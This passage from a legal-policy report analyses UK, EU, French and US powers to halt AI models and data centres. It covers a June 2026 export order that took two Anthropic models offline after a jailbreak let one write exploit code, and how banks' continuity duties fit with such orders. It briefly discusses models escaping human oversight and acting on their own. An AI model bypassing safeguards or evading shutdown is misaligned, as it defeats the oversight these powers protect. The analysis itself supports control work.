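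The restart conditions also apply only to an operator that has shut down. If the developer starts the same model at another company's data centre in another region, that company is not restarting anything and has no investigation to finish. Clement-Jones's version partly closes this gap by also placing duties on AI providers, which, as written, include a foreign developer whose model is widely available in the UK.

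#### Refusal, court relief and compensation

Both versions make it an offence to fail to meet the preparation duties, but neither expressly makes it an offence to refuse the shutdown direction. An operator could install the switch, hold every drill and then decline to use it when the minister ordered a shutdown. The powers to enter and turn off systems depend on the same offence, so they have the same weakness. Because the list of duties is open-ended, a minister could fix this by adding a duty to obey to the regulations, but it would be safer to put that duty in the clause.

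The right to apply to the High Court has a similar flaw, because it would arise only where officials had used the enforcement powers. The court could then confirm, change or cancel the requirements, or order compensation. A company that made officials carry out the shutdown could therefore ask for compensation, while one that obeyed the direction at once would have no such right. It could still seek judicial review, but that rarely leads to damages. Tenants such as our bank have no right to apply under the clause.

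Clement-Jones's version also contains drafting errors. It adds a subsection on prison terms and renumbers the ones that follow, but keeps the old cross-references. As written, the duty to tell an operator about its right to go to court applies when the minister uses powers under the subsection on prison terms. An operator resisting a shutdown would raise this error, though a judge would probably correct it because it is so obvious.

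#### Parliament's role

Within seven days of giving a last-resort direction, the minister would have to lay a report before Parliament with the direction and the reasons for it, and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. The direction would need no vote and have no expiry date, whereas emergency regulations lapse if Parliament does nothing. This suits a danger that may last for months but leaves Parliament little control.

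The clause would also require a report every six months on possible causes of AI emergencies, including systems that escape human oversight. Planning authorities would have to consider guidance on helping operators comply, so a council might ask about shutdown equipment before approving a new data centre.

#### Why the government refused

MPs debated new clause 12 with dozens of other amendments on 16 June 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). They voted on only three amendments that day, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), and new clause 12 was not among them. The Lords then considered the bill in Grand Committee on 1 and 3 September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Peers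 do not vote in Grand Committee, so an amendment that the government opposes cannot pass there.

The Cabinet Office, which leads on AI safety, replied for the government. A spokesperson told the BBC that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is very worried about advanced AI, similarly objected that an emergency switch in Britain would do little against superintelligent systems built in the United States.

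This is a strong objection to relying on the clause alone, because most leading developers are American and an attacker abroad can attack a British hospital with a model that never runs in Britain. But the objection doesn't apply to a model that runs in a British data centre or inside a British electricity company's systems. Shutting down that copy would help even if others kept running abroad. The planned AI Growth Zones would also increase the amount of computing that a British order could stop.

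Others accepted the proposal but considered it incomplete. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, reported the view that British firms must also reduce their reliance on foreign technology. A power to shut systems down would not keep them available if a foreign government withdrew access. In the June debate, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, pointed to a recent US decision to cut off foreign users of an Anthropic model.

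As of December 2026, the last-resort clause is not law, and it is unlikely to become law while the government opposes it. The bill is still before Parliament. Until the bill becomes law and ministers bring Part 4 into force, a company that receives a "Part 4 direction" may treat it as a request.

### What the EU AI Act can withdraw

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can perform many tasks. A system, such as our bank's fraud screening, is a product built with a model. The European Commission supervises providers of general-purpose models through its AI Office, while national market surveillance authorities supervise most systems.

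Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission can enforce the request under Article 101 by fining a provider that fails to comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €73 billion, the maximum fine would be €2.19 billion. Providers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on 2 August 2026.

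Article 93 allows such requests where they are "necessary and appropriate". Before the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk (a risk from the most capable models that could spread widely), it needs an evaluation that raises serious and substantiated concern. The article does not repeat this condition for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. A provider would argue that these measures need at least as strict a test because they are harsher, and a cautious Commission would carry out the evaluation anyway.

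The procedure is quicker than suspending a critical supplier under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. The Commission normally gives the provider at least ten working days to comment, but can shorten or skip this period in an urgent case. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first, but does not have to. The provider can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

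#### Whether a withdrawal switches anything off

The act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems. Withdrawal prevents a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall aims at returning the system to its provider or at "taking out of service or disabling the use" of it. The definitions do not mention models, but the words presumably mean much the same in Article 93.

Withdrawing a model therefore ends its sale but leaves the computers running it, so it is not a halt order. A recall does more, because the provider must stop customers from using the model. If customers reach the model over the internet, the provider can do this by cutting off their access. It can still keep the files, run the model for its own staff or serve customers outside the EU, possibly from a data centre in Ireland or Sweden. If customers have downloaded the model, the provider may be unable to disable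 their copies.

The provider is also the only party that Article 93 binds, so the Commission cannot use it to order a cloud company to switch off chips or a landlord to cut the power. The act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so a training run that went wrong would be outside the Commission's power. A recall may be enough if the danger comes from many people using a model, but it works poorly against a model that acts on its own, because that model does not depend on customers.

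#### National authorities

Article 79 of the AI Act lets national authorities act against individual AI systems that endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority evaluates the system, and if it finds a breach of the act, it orders the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the operator does nothing, the authority can prohibit the system on its national market. Other countries and the Commission may then object.

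This procedure is of limited use for now because authorities cannot find a breach of the act's main duties for high-risk systems until those duties apply. Under EU product safety law, if a product poses a serious risk and nothing else works, authorities can also make internet companies block access to a website or app through which a supplier sells it. That could cut off a chatbot's users in one country, but the chatbot would keep running.

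### Emergency powers in France

The AI Act leaves national security to the member states, so a true halt depends more on each country's emergency law. France has several powers that could be used to order one, and its courts have ruled on a government decision to switch off a digital service.

Each French department has a prefect, who represents the national government. The code on local government lets the prefect requisition any property or service and "prescribe any useful measure" until a threat to public safety ends, provided that the case is urgent, the threat requires it and the prefect's ordinary means are no longer enough. This power could plausibly cover an order to shut down a data centre in the department. An order takes effect as soon as the prefect signs and serves it. It must give reasons, and a judge, who normally rules within 48 hours, can suspend it if it seriously and obviously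 breaches a fundamental freedom. A person who refuses to comply risks six months in prison and a fine of €10,000, and a court can add a penalty payment to force compliance.

If the model runs in two French regions, two prefects may have to act. For a national response, a military planning law of 2013 let the prime minister impose measures on "operators of vital importance" during a major crisis affecting information systems, and set a fine of €150,000 for managers who disobey. France has been revising this part of its defence code to implement the EU's newer resilience directives, so an order should cite the version in force on the day it is issued. The power covers only designated operators, and the operator of a data centre full of AI chips may not be one.

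The case that tested this in court arose in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, where the French prime minister blocked the social network TikTok for about two weeks during riots in May 2024. No statute clearly allowed this. France's law on states of emergency permits the interruption of online services that incite or glorify terrorism, but the government relied instead on the doctrine of exceptional circumstances, which French judges developed for crises that ordinary law does not foresee.

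In April 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled that the TikTok block was unlawful. The court accepted that a prime minister may interrupt an online service without specific statutory authority if events are exceptionally serious and no other technical measure is immediately available, but only for as long as the authorities need to find and put in place something less drastic. The block was unlawful because it was total, had no set end date and did not depend on a search for alternatives.

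A French halt order would be much safer in court if it followed that judgment by explaining why no narrower measure would work that day, setting an end date and committing officials to look for a narrower measure in the meantime. The TikTok case was about freedom of expression, whereas a shutdown of AI chips would mostly affect property and business, so a court might give the government more discretion. If the site also ran services for hospitals and banks, however, the judges would look closely at whether officials had tried to spare them.

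### Which power fits which halt

| Power | In force in December 2026 | What it could stop | Fastest use | Penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK emergency regulations | Yes | A model, hardware or a site in the UK | Hours | Up to 3 months in prison and a fine |
| UK Part 4 directions | No | A system at a regulated company; possibly a site | Probably hours to days | Up to £17 million or 10% of turnover |
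| UK last-resort clause | No; the government opposes it | A widely available AI system, or a site | Hours, once regulations exist | None stated for refusing the direction |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Since August 2026 | Supply and use of a model in the EU | Days if urgent; otherwise weeks | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | Partly | Supply and use of one AI system | Weeks | National law |
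| French prefect's order | Yes | Probably a site or a system in one department | Hours | 6 months in prison and €10,000 |

A British minister who needed to stop a data centre this week would therefore have to make emergency regulations and get both Houses of Parliament to approve them within seven days of laying them. In France, a prefect could order a data centre to stop while the Commission asked the developer to recall the model across the EU. None of these powers gives officials control of machines in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

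## Reading the US powers and the June 2026 order that took two AI models offline

US officials can give orders to most of the leading AI developers, but Congress has never passed a law for halting an AI model or a data centre. An official who wants to halt one has to adapt a law written for exports, sanctions, wartime communications or military supplies. In June 2026 the Commerce Department adapted export law, and within hours Anthropic had withdrawn its two newest models from customers worldwide.

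### Four powers written for other purposes

Export controls restrict what American companies send abroad. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives this power to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security issues the licences. The bureau can send a company an "is informed" letter, a notice that it now needs a licence for a particular item. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the bureau had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. This is probably the quickest of the four powers, but it only governs who receives a technology, so an American company could keep running a dangerous model in Virginia for American customers without a licence.

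The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the basis for most American sanctions. Once the president has declared an emergency over a threat from abroad, the government can block dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. Sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The act would suit an order against a Chinese developer better than one against an American developer, whose model may pose no foreign threat. It also exempts "informational materials", such as books and films, and a developer could argue that a model's answers are covered by that exemption.

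Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take over communications facilities. The president can use this power over radio stations in a national emergency, but over wire networks, which Congress added in 1942, only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. An AI data centre mostly processes data, so its owner could argue that it is not a communications facility. If officials instead cut the cables that serve the data centre, an AI model there would be isolated but still running, and every other tenant would lose its connection too.

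Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the government could put military orders ahead of civilian ones. The act also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. The government might use this power to halt a model indirectly by allocating its chips to a government task, but that would strain a law meant to get things made. Many of the act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them, so an official should check that they are in force. The act's liability protection would be worth copying into a halt law. Under it, nobody is liable for damages or penalties that result from complying with an order under the act. That protects a company in American courts, but it would not bind a European bank supervisor.

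### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Anthropic received the government's directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The directive was an "is informed" letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a licence before it could give any foreign national access to either model. This requirement applied worldwide, including to foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff, "until further notice", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The company had about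 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties, as PYMNTS reported in *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). Under the 2018 act, a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

According to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, the stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models. Lutnick gave no supporting facts in the letter. Anthropic understood from talking with officials that they were worried about a jailbreak, a way of bypassing a model's safeguards.

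### The dispute over the evidence

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it, had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI official, described this as enabling a working cyber weapon. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the administration reluctantly imposed the export control as a last resort.

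Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other models could find them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this result, but it named the models, so Amazon or the government could repeat the test. If the result is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did very little to keep this technique from an attacker. However, Anthropic then took less than three weeks to train a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, so the repair that officials reportedly wanted was possible. The filter also blocks a larger number of harmless programming requests.

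The company complied with the order but objected to it. It argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and that the same standard would stop nearly every new model in the industry. It did not object to government blocking powers in principle, but wanted them to be used through a process set by statute, with clear rules and technical evidence.

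### Whether export law reached that far

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, in the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the export regulations, lets the bureau require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

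The main legal difficulty is whether using a model counts as exporting it. The regulations treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a customer who sends Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, not the weights (the numbers that make up the model). The bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members did not think the power already existed.

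The government's best reply is probably that access can transfer some of a model's ability even though the weights never move. This can happen through distillation, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unpersuasive, because the regulations do not treat releasing a program's machine-readable code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein considers a narrower theory, that particular answers could be controlled technology if they help someone build a cyber weapon. That might justify blocking those answers, but the order also stopped foreigners from using Fable 5 to summarise a contract.

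The order's geographical reach is also hard to reconcile with the military-intelligence provision, which is aimed at certain countries. The order covered an accountant in Toronto as fully as an intelligence officer in Moscow.

Four House members, two from each party, also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 act (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing of the most advanced models, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

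Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. The legal basis for the order was doubtful, but the models were offline long before a judge could have considered it. The department lifted the controls a week after the suit, which left a court little to suspend. The 2018 act also exempts export decisions from the statute under which courts normally review federal agencies, so anyone challenging a future letter would have to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

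### From a ban on foreigners to a shutdown for everyone

The order did not bar American citizens or permanent residents from using either model, but Anthropic disabled both for all customers because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Many customers share the same servers, and a company's American office may use the same account as its office in Paris. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, calls a global shutdown "the path of least resistance". Few companies facing possible criminal penalties and a 90-minute deadline would have tried a narrower block.

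The withdrawal also had to cover the cloud companies that resell Anthropic's models. Amazon Web Services said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Spare capacity in other cloud regions did not help customers, because every region depended on the same permission from Anthropic. This is encouraging for an official planning to halt a model, because geo-redundancy need not keep the model available if its developer controls access everywhere and cooperates.

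Several related models stayed online.

| Model | During the suspension | How access returned |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Off for all customers | Worldwide on 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | Off for all customers until 26 June | Approved US organisations from 26 June; controls lifted on 30 June |
| Mythos Preview, an earlier version | Some early testers kept it | Not applicable to those testers |
| Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models | Available as before | Not applicable |

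Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to about 200 organisations after the model found thousands of software vulnerabilities. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco kept their access, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was cut off. Lutnick's letter named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An official who orders a halt because of a model's capabilities should therefore find out which earlier versions share them.

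The distinction between Americans and foreigners also caused a diplomatic problem. The European Commission warned within two days that the controls should not be discriminatory, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

### How access returned

Lutnick first relaxed the order two weeks later, on 26 June. He exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

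The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day and promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible. Customers who bought the model through a cloud company could therefore have waited longer than those who bought it directly.

By then Anthropic had added the new filter and promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help with testing, and faster warnings about serious jailbreaks. Neither the letter of 12 June nor Anthropic's account of the settlement gives general criteria for lifting such an order. The four House members had asked what those criteria were and who would decide. A bank deciding whether to wait or move to another supplier would have needed the same answers, because an 18-day outage requires a very different plan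 from a two-day one.

### Banks and other regulated users

No bank appears to have said publicly that it lost a service, switched models or reported an incident because of the suspension. *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order* (Crosman, 2026) reports that JPMorganChase had been testing Mythos, but a bank can stop a test without customers noticing. The loudest complaints came from security and technology companies. *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that more than a hundred executives, including some from Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the administration to lift the ban, arguing that it deprived defenders of the best tools for finding flaws.

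The silence from banks is only weak evidence that they had no trouble, because they usually report incidents to their supervisors in confidence. But serious disruption would have been surprising, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and a bank would normally test a model for far longer before using it to screen payments. Canepa reported in July that euro area banks had no access to Mythos.

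The most likely exception is a firm whose software switches automatically to a supplier's newest model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies about such integrations and advised them to look for tools that called either model indirectly. Opus 4.8 was an obvious replacement, but the law firm noted that a company might first have to validate it and check the rules for its sector. It also recommended recording when access stopped and which model took over. If a supervisor later asked our bank about an outage, that record would help show that an order to its supplier had caused it.

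European and British supervisors concentrated on a different danger, cyber-attacks that use AI. On 7 July the European Central Bank told the largest euro area banks to submit plans by 31 October for dealing with such attacks, according to Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026). The Bank of England and the US Federal Reserve took a softer tone on the same threat, Canepa reported. By October, American and European regulators were also asking banks about AI agents, Chinese-built models and plans for recovering from cyber-attacks, according to Constantin's *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (2026). Of these measures, only the questions about recovery plans come close to addressing the withdrawal of a model.

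### A cooperative company and a three-day-old model

The June 2026 order is good evidence that a government can cut off an AI service worldwide within hours if the developer obeys. Anthropic complied even though it considered the order unjustified, and nobody had to enter a building or disconnect a cable. A developer that refused would have faced prosecution, but that takes months, and its model could have stayed online in the meantime unless officials also served orders on the cloud companies.

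The case is much weaker evidence about halting computing. Anthropic withdrew access but did not have to switch off any chips or delete any files. It spent the next two weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards, so the model almost certainly kept running inside the company. Running it internally was acceptable when the worry was what foreign customers might do with it. But like a withdrawal under the EU's AI Act, such an order would do little against a model acting on its own.

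A model that had been in use for longer would also be harder to withdraw. After three days, most customers could return to whatever they had used the week before, but after two years a bank may have dismissed the staff who did the work by hand and let its older fraud-screening method fall out of date.

A letter to one company also could not withdraw a model that anyone can download. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was among the models that found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests. Moonshot has released models in its Kimi K2 family for download.

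### Proposals for a purpose-built power

Two members of the House, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. CyberScoop reports that it would let the government's cybersecurity agency order developers of the most advanced models to install ways to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, but doubts that such switches would solve the problem. Like the preparation duties in Britain's proposed last-resort clause, this would make a later halt easier. It would help most when a developer wanted to comply but had no quick way to do so, which was not Anthropic's difficulty in June.

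Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to be able to act earlier. In an essay published days before Lutnick's letter, he argued that officials should be able to block the release of a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, with protection against political favouritism. He opposes a general pause, but his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes that the government also be able to block risky training. The plan includes mandatory risk assessments, evaluators inside the laboratories, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor.

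Sacks, now an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", accusing established companies of seeking rules that suit them and burden their rivals, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is somewhat convincing for the assessments and resident evaluators, which a large laboratory can afford more easily than a small one. It is less convincing for the power to block training, which would mostly affect the companies training the most powerful models, including Anthropic. Sacks had also defended the June order, which gave officials much the same control over a release but without outside assessors or published criteria.

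A power to halt training would largely avoid the conflict with continuity duties, because no bank depends on a model still in training. Officials could stop a training run without interrupting payments, as long as the chips were not also serving customers.

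## Deciding which duty gives way

A bank, cloud company or AI developer that received a valid halt order today would have little legal basis for refusing. Resilience law would prevent a shutdown only if the continuity duty were absolute, obeying the order breached that duty, a regulator would punish the firm for the breach, and the duty outranked the order. For most firms, all four conditions are false or doubtful. Clearing houses are the main exception.

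### Telling a conflict from a missed target

Two laws conflict only if no action would satisfy both. To test this, a lawyer can list what each law requires of the firm on the day of the order, then look for an action that meets both lists. If our bank can switch off region A and run its payments from region B, it can obey the order and meet its continuity duty.

| Situation | Example | What resolves it |
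|---|---|---|
| A true conflict of laws | An order stops both sites of a central counterparty, which must complete the day's payments "in all circumstances" | A rule of precedence, or an exemption |
| A missed target that the law tolerates | An order stops region A, and our bank restores payments in six hours instead of 15 minutes | Evidence that the bank had prepared properly |
| A practical obstacle | An order stops the fraud model in region A, and software restarts it in region B | Finding the copies and disabling the failover |

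People tend to describe all of these cases as conflicts and then propose the wrong remedy. A legal exemption would not stop the fraud model from restarting, and disabling failover would not enable the central counterparty to pay.

### Duties that sound absolute

A firm that wanted to refuse a halt order would look for the most absolute wording in the law. Besides the rule for central counterparties, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires data reporting firms, which publish and report trades for others, to have the resources to offer their services "at all times". A bank also remains responsible for its obligations "at all times" when a supplier runs its systems.

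Only the rule for central counterparties requires firms to achieve a specific result. Data reporting firms have to maintain backup facilities, and "at all times" describes the purpose of those facilities. The phrase about suppliers establishes who is responsible but sets no limit on how long a service may be down. A bank's own duties are worded more softly, with "aiming to" in the EU act and "severe but plausible" in the British rules, so they allow some outages. The continuity duty is therefore not absolute for banks or their suppliers, but it is close to absolute for central counterparties.

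### When obedience is a breach

The EU act mostly regulates how our bank prepares for disruption. If the bank switches off region A on a minister's order, whether it is in breach depends mainly on what it had done before the order arrived. This is so even though stopping a payment system on purpose looks worse than losing one to a fire.

A firm that obeys a halt order can still breach its continuity duty if it stops more than it has to. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic went further than the US order required, arguing that the order's scope left it no choice. Anthropic, as a developer, owed no continuity duty under these rules, but a bank does. If a bank were ordered to stop its fraud model and also took down its payment ledger because it could not separate the two, the order would explain only part of the outage. Article 9 already requires the bank to design its network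 so that it can cut off individual parts, so being unable to separate the two systems would be evidence of a breach.

A long halt is harder to judge. If region A stays off for a month, our bank runs its payments from region B with no spare, and a fault there would stop them all. The act gives no grace period for rebuilding redundancy. A supervisor would presumably accept a few days without a spare, but after several weeks it would expect the bank to have rented capacity elsewhere.

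### The risk of punishment

Punishment is the most realistic of the four worries, because the EU act contains no defence for a firm that obeyed another authority. Individuals can be liable too. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for how he had overseen the bank's supplier before the failed IT migration of 2018, not for the outage itself. No financial regulator appears to have penalised anyone for an outage caused by a government order, although there have been few such outages.

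A judgment from competition law would help a bank that obeyed a halt order. In 2003 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a consortium of Italian match manufacturers that had shared out the market under national legislation. The Court held that the Italian competition authority had to set the legislation aside if it conflicted with EU law, but could not penalise the manufacturers for past conduct that the legislation had required. The Court relied on legal certainty, a principle that applies well beyond competition law. A bank could therefore cite the judgment even if a court later found the halt order unlawful, though the judgment would help only if the order had bound the bank.

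British regulators can remove the duty itself. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the FCA or the PRA may waive or modify a rule for a firm that asks or consents. The regulator must be satisfied that compliance would be unduly burdensome or would not serve the rule's purpose, and that the waiver would not harm the regulator's objectives. The regulators normally publish their waivers, and publication could reveal a secret halt.

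EU supervisors have no similar power to release one bank from an EU regulation. They can decline to impose a penalty, and if they do impose one, Article 51 requires them to consider how far the bank cooperated and whether it had breached the rules before. Supervisors can also relax their demands quickly when a whole sector is in trouble. On 12 March 2020, the day after the World Health Organization described COVID-19 as a pandemic, the European Central Bank let banks operate below some of its usual capital and liquidity levels. A bank can be less sure of such relief when it is the only one in trouble.

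A member state might be able to settle the matter within its own administration. In September 2026, Andrea Biondi, an advocate general at the Court of Justice of the EU who proposes rulings to its judges, concluded that a national security body may issue opinions that bind other public authorities (Court of Justice of the EU, *Avocat général Biondi : l’exclusion des marchés publics*, 2026). The case concerned Lithuania's exclusion of two companies from public contracts on security grounds. On that reasoning, a state could make a minister's halt order binding on its own bank supervisor, which would then have difficulty justifying a fine against a bank that obeyed. The European Central Bank, which directly supervises the largest euro area banks, is not part of any national administration and would have to reach its own view.

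### Whether the duty outranks the order

Since 1964 the Court of Justice has held that EU law takes precedence over national law. The Digital Operational Resilience Act is an EU regulation, and a minister's order is an ordinary national measure. If the two conflicted, a national judge would have to set the order aside.

Article 1(3) undermines this otherwise good argument, because it makes the act "without prejudice" to member states' responsibility for public security, defence and national security. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which ranks above any regulation, also provides that "national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State", as quoted in *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance*.

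EU law still limits what ministers can do under the proviso. Article 1(3) ends "in accordance with Union law", and recital 17 of the act preserves review by the Court of Justice. The Court held in Protectus in 2024 that a national security purpose "cannot render EU law inapplicable". MediaLaws' *5G Infrastructure, National Security and EU Constitutionalism* describes how Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta applied that judgment in March 2026 to Estonia's restrictions on Huawei equipment in the networks of the telecoms company Elisa Eesti.

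Ćapeta concluded that a state may exclude equipment because its manufacturer threatens national security, but not on a general suspicion. The authorities must assess the particular equipment, its use and the risks, and a court must be able to review whether the measure is proportionate (Court of Justice of the EU, *Advocate General Ćapeta*, 2026). Biondi similarly requires an assessment of the individual case, a reasoned decision and access to a judge. Neither opinion binds the Court, but they are consistent with each other and with Protectus. A minister who orders "all AI chips in the country" off because AI in general is dangerous would have difficulty defending the order. An order against one model should survive review if it is supported by evidence of what the model did and an explanation of why nothing milder would work.

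The proviso also covers only security. If a city council closed both sites of a central counterparty because their generators were too noisy, the council could not rely on Article 1(3). The counterparty would have a strong case that the judge must set the closure aside, at least until it had completed the day's payments.

The primacy of EU law doesn't settle which duty gives way when the order comes from the EU itself. If the Commission made a developer recall a model under the AI Act, the conflict would be between that act and the resilience act, which are EU regulations of equal rank. A judge would try to interpret them so that banks could comply with both. This should be easy, because the recall removes one supplier's model and the resilience act already requires banks to prepare for losing a supplier.

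EU law no longer takes precedence over domestic statutes in the UK, and the EU rules that Britain kept for central counterparties and depositories lost their special rank at the end of 2023. Emergency regulations can override acts of Parliament, the FCA's handbook and the PRA's rulebook, but they cannot amend the Human Rights Act 1998 or the emergency powers part of the Civil Contingencies Act. A minister making emergency regulations could therefore remove a true conflict with the financial rules by including a single provision. A direction under another statute might leave those rules in force, and the bank would then have to rely on the FCA's guidance against improper restarts or get a waiver.

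### An order to a bank's own data centre

Suppose a dangerous model has got into a data centre that our bank owns in region A, and the bank's own government orders the bank to shut the site down. The bank owes the continuity duty and must also obey the order.

The bank should switch off region A, check that its data in region B are sound, and restart payments there without the fraud model. That satisfies the order and, if the bank prepared well, the EU act or the British rules.

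EU law does give the bank a defence against claims from customers whose payments arrived late. Article 93 of the 2015 payment services directive excludes a bank's liability for late or failed payments where "other legal obligations" under EU or national law bind it. British payment rules have a similar defence. The bank still has to show that the order caused the delay. If payments were late because nobody had tested region B, a customer could reasonably argue that the order was not the cause.

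If the order stops both sites, our bank cannot make payments. No article of the resilience act requires a bank never to stop, so the act tolerates the outage if the bank prepared for one. A central counterparty, however, could not comply with both the order and its resilience duties. Under the national security proviso, the minister's order should prevail, but the counterparty would want its supervisor to confirm this in writing before it missed the day's payments.

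### An order to the cloud company

If the bank rents its machines from a cloud company and the minister orders that company to stop all AI chips in region A, the company has to obey, and its contract with the bank is no excuse for refusing. The bank's duty still applies in full, because Article 28 keeps it responsible whoever runs its systems.

No single party owes both duties in this case, so there is no conflict of laws. But the bank and the minister are both worse off than if the order had been addressed to the bank. The bank has no order of its own to show its supervisor. Its defence against customers is also weaker because the order does not bind it, so it has to rely on a different part of Article 93, which covers abnormal and unforeseeable circumstances whose effects it could not have avoided despite all efforts. A bank that could have switched to region B will struggle to show that.

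The bank may lawfully restart the fraud model at a second cloud company, and its continuity duty gives it a reason to do so. Supervisors can only partly solve this problem for the minister. The FCA and the PRA can impose a requirement on a bank, immediately if necessary, when this would advance their objectives. They could require the bank to keep the model off if it threatened customers or markets, but their legal basis would be weaker if the danger were to hospitals. EU supervisors can generally order a bank to stop something only if it has breached financial rules.

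The bank can best protect itself by keeping evidence of what happened. Article 11 already requires it to keep readily accessible records of what it did before and during a disruption. It should add written confirmation from the cloud company that an order caused the outage, with the time and the systems affected. If the company can't confirm this because of secrecy, the bank can ask its supervisor to obtain the order from the minister.

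### A US order that cuts off a European bank

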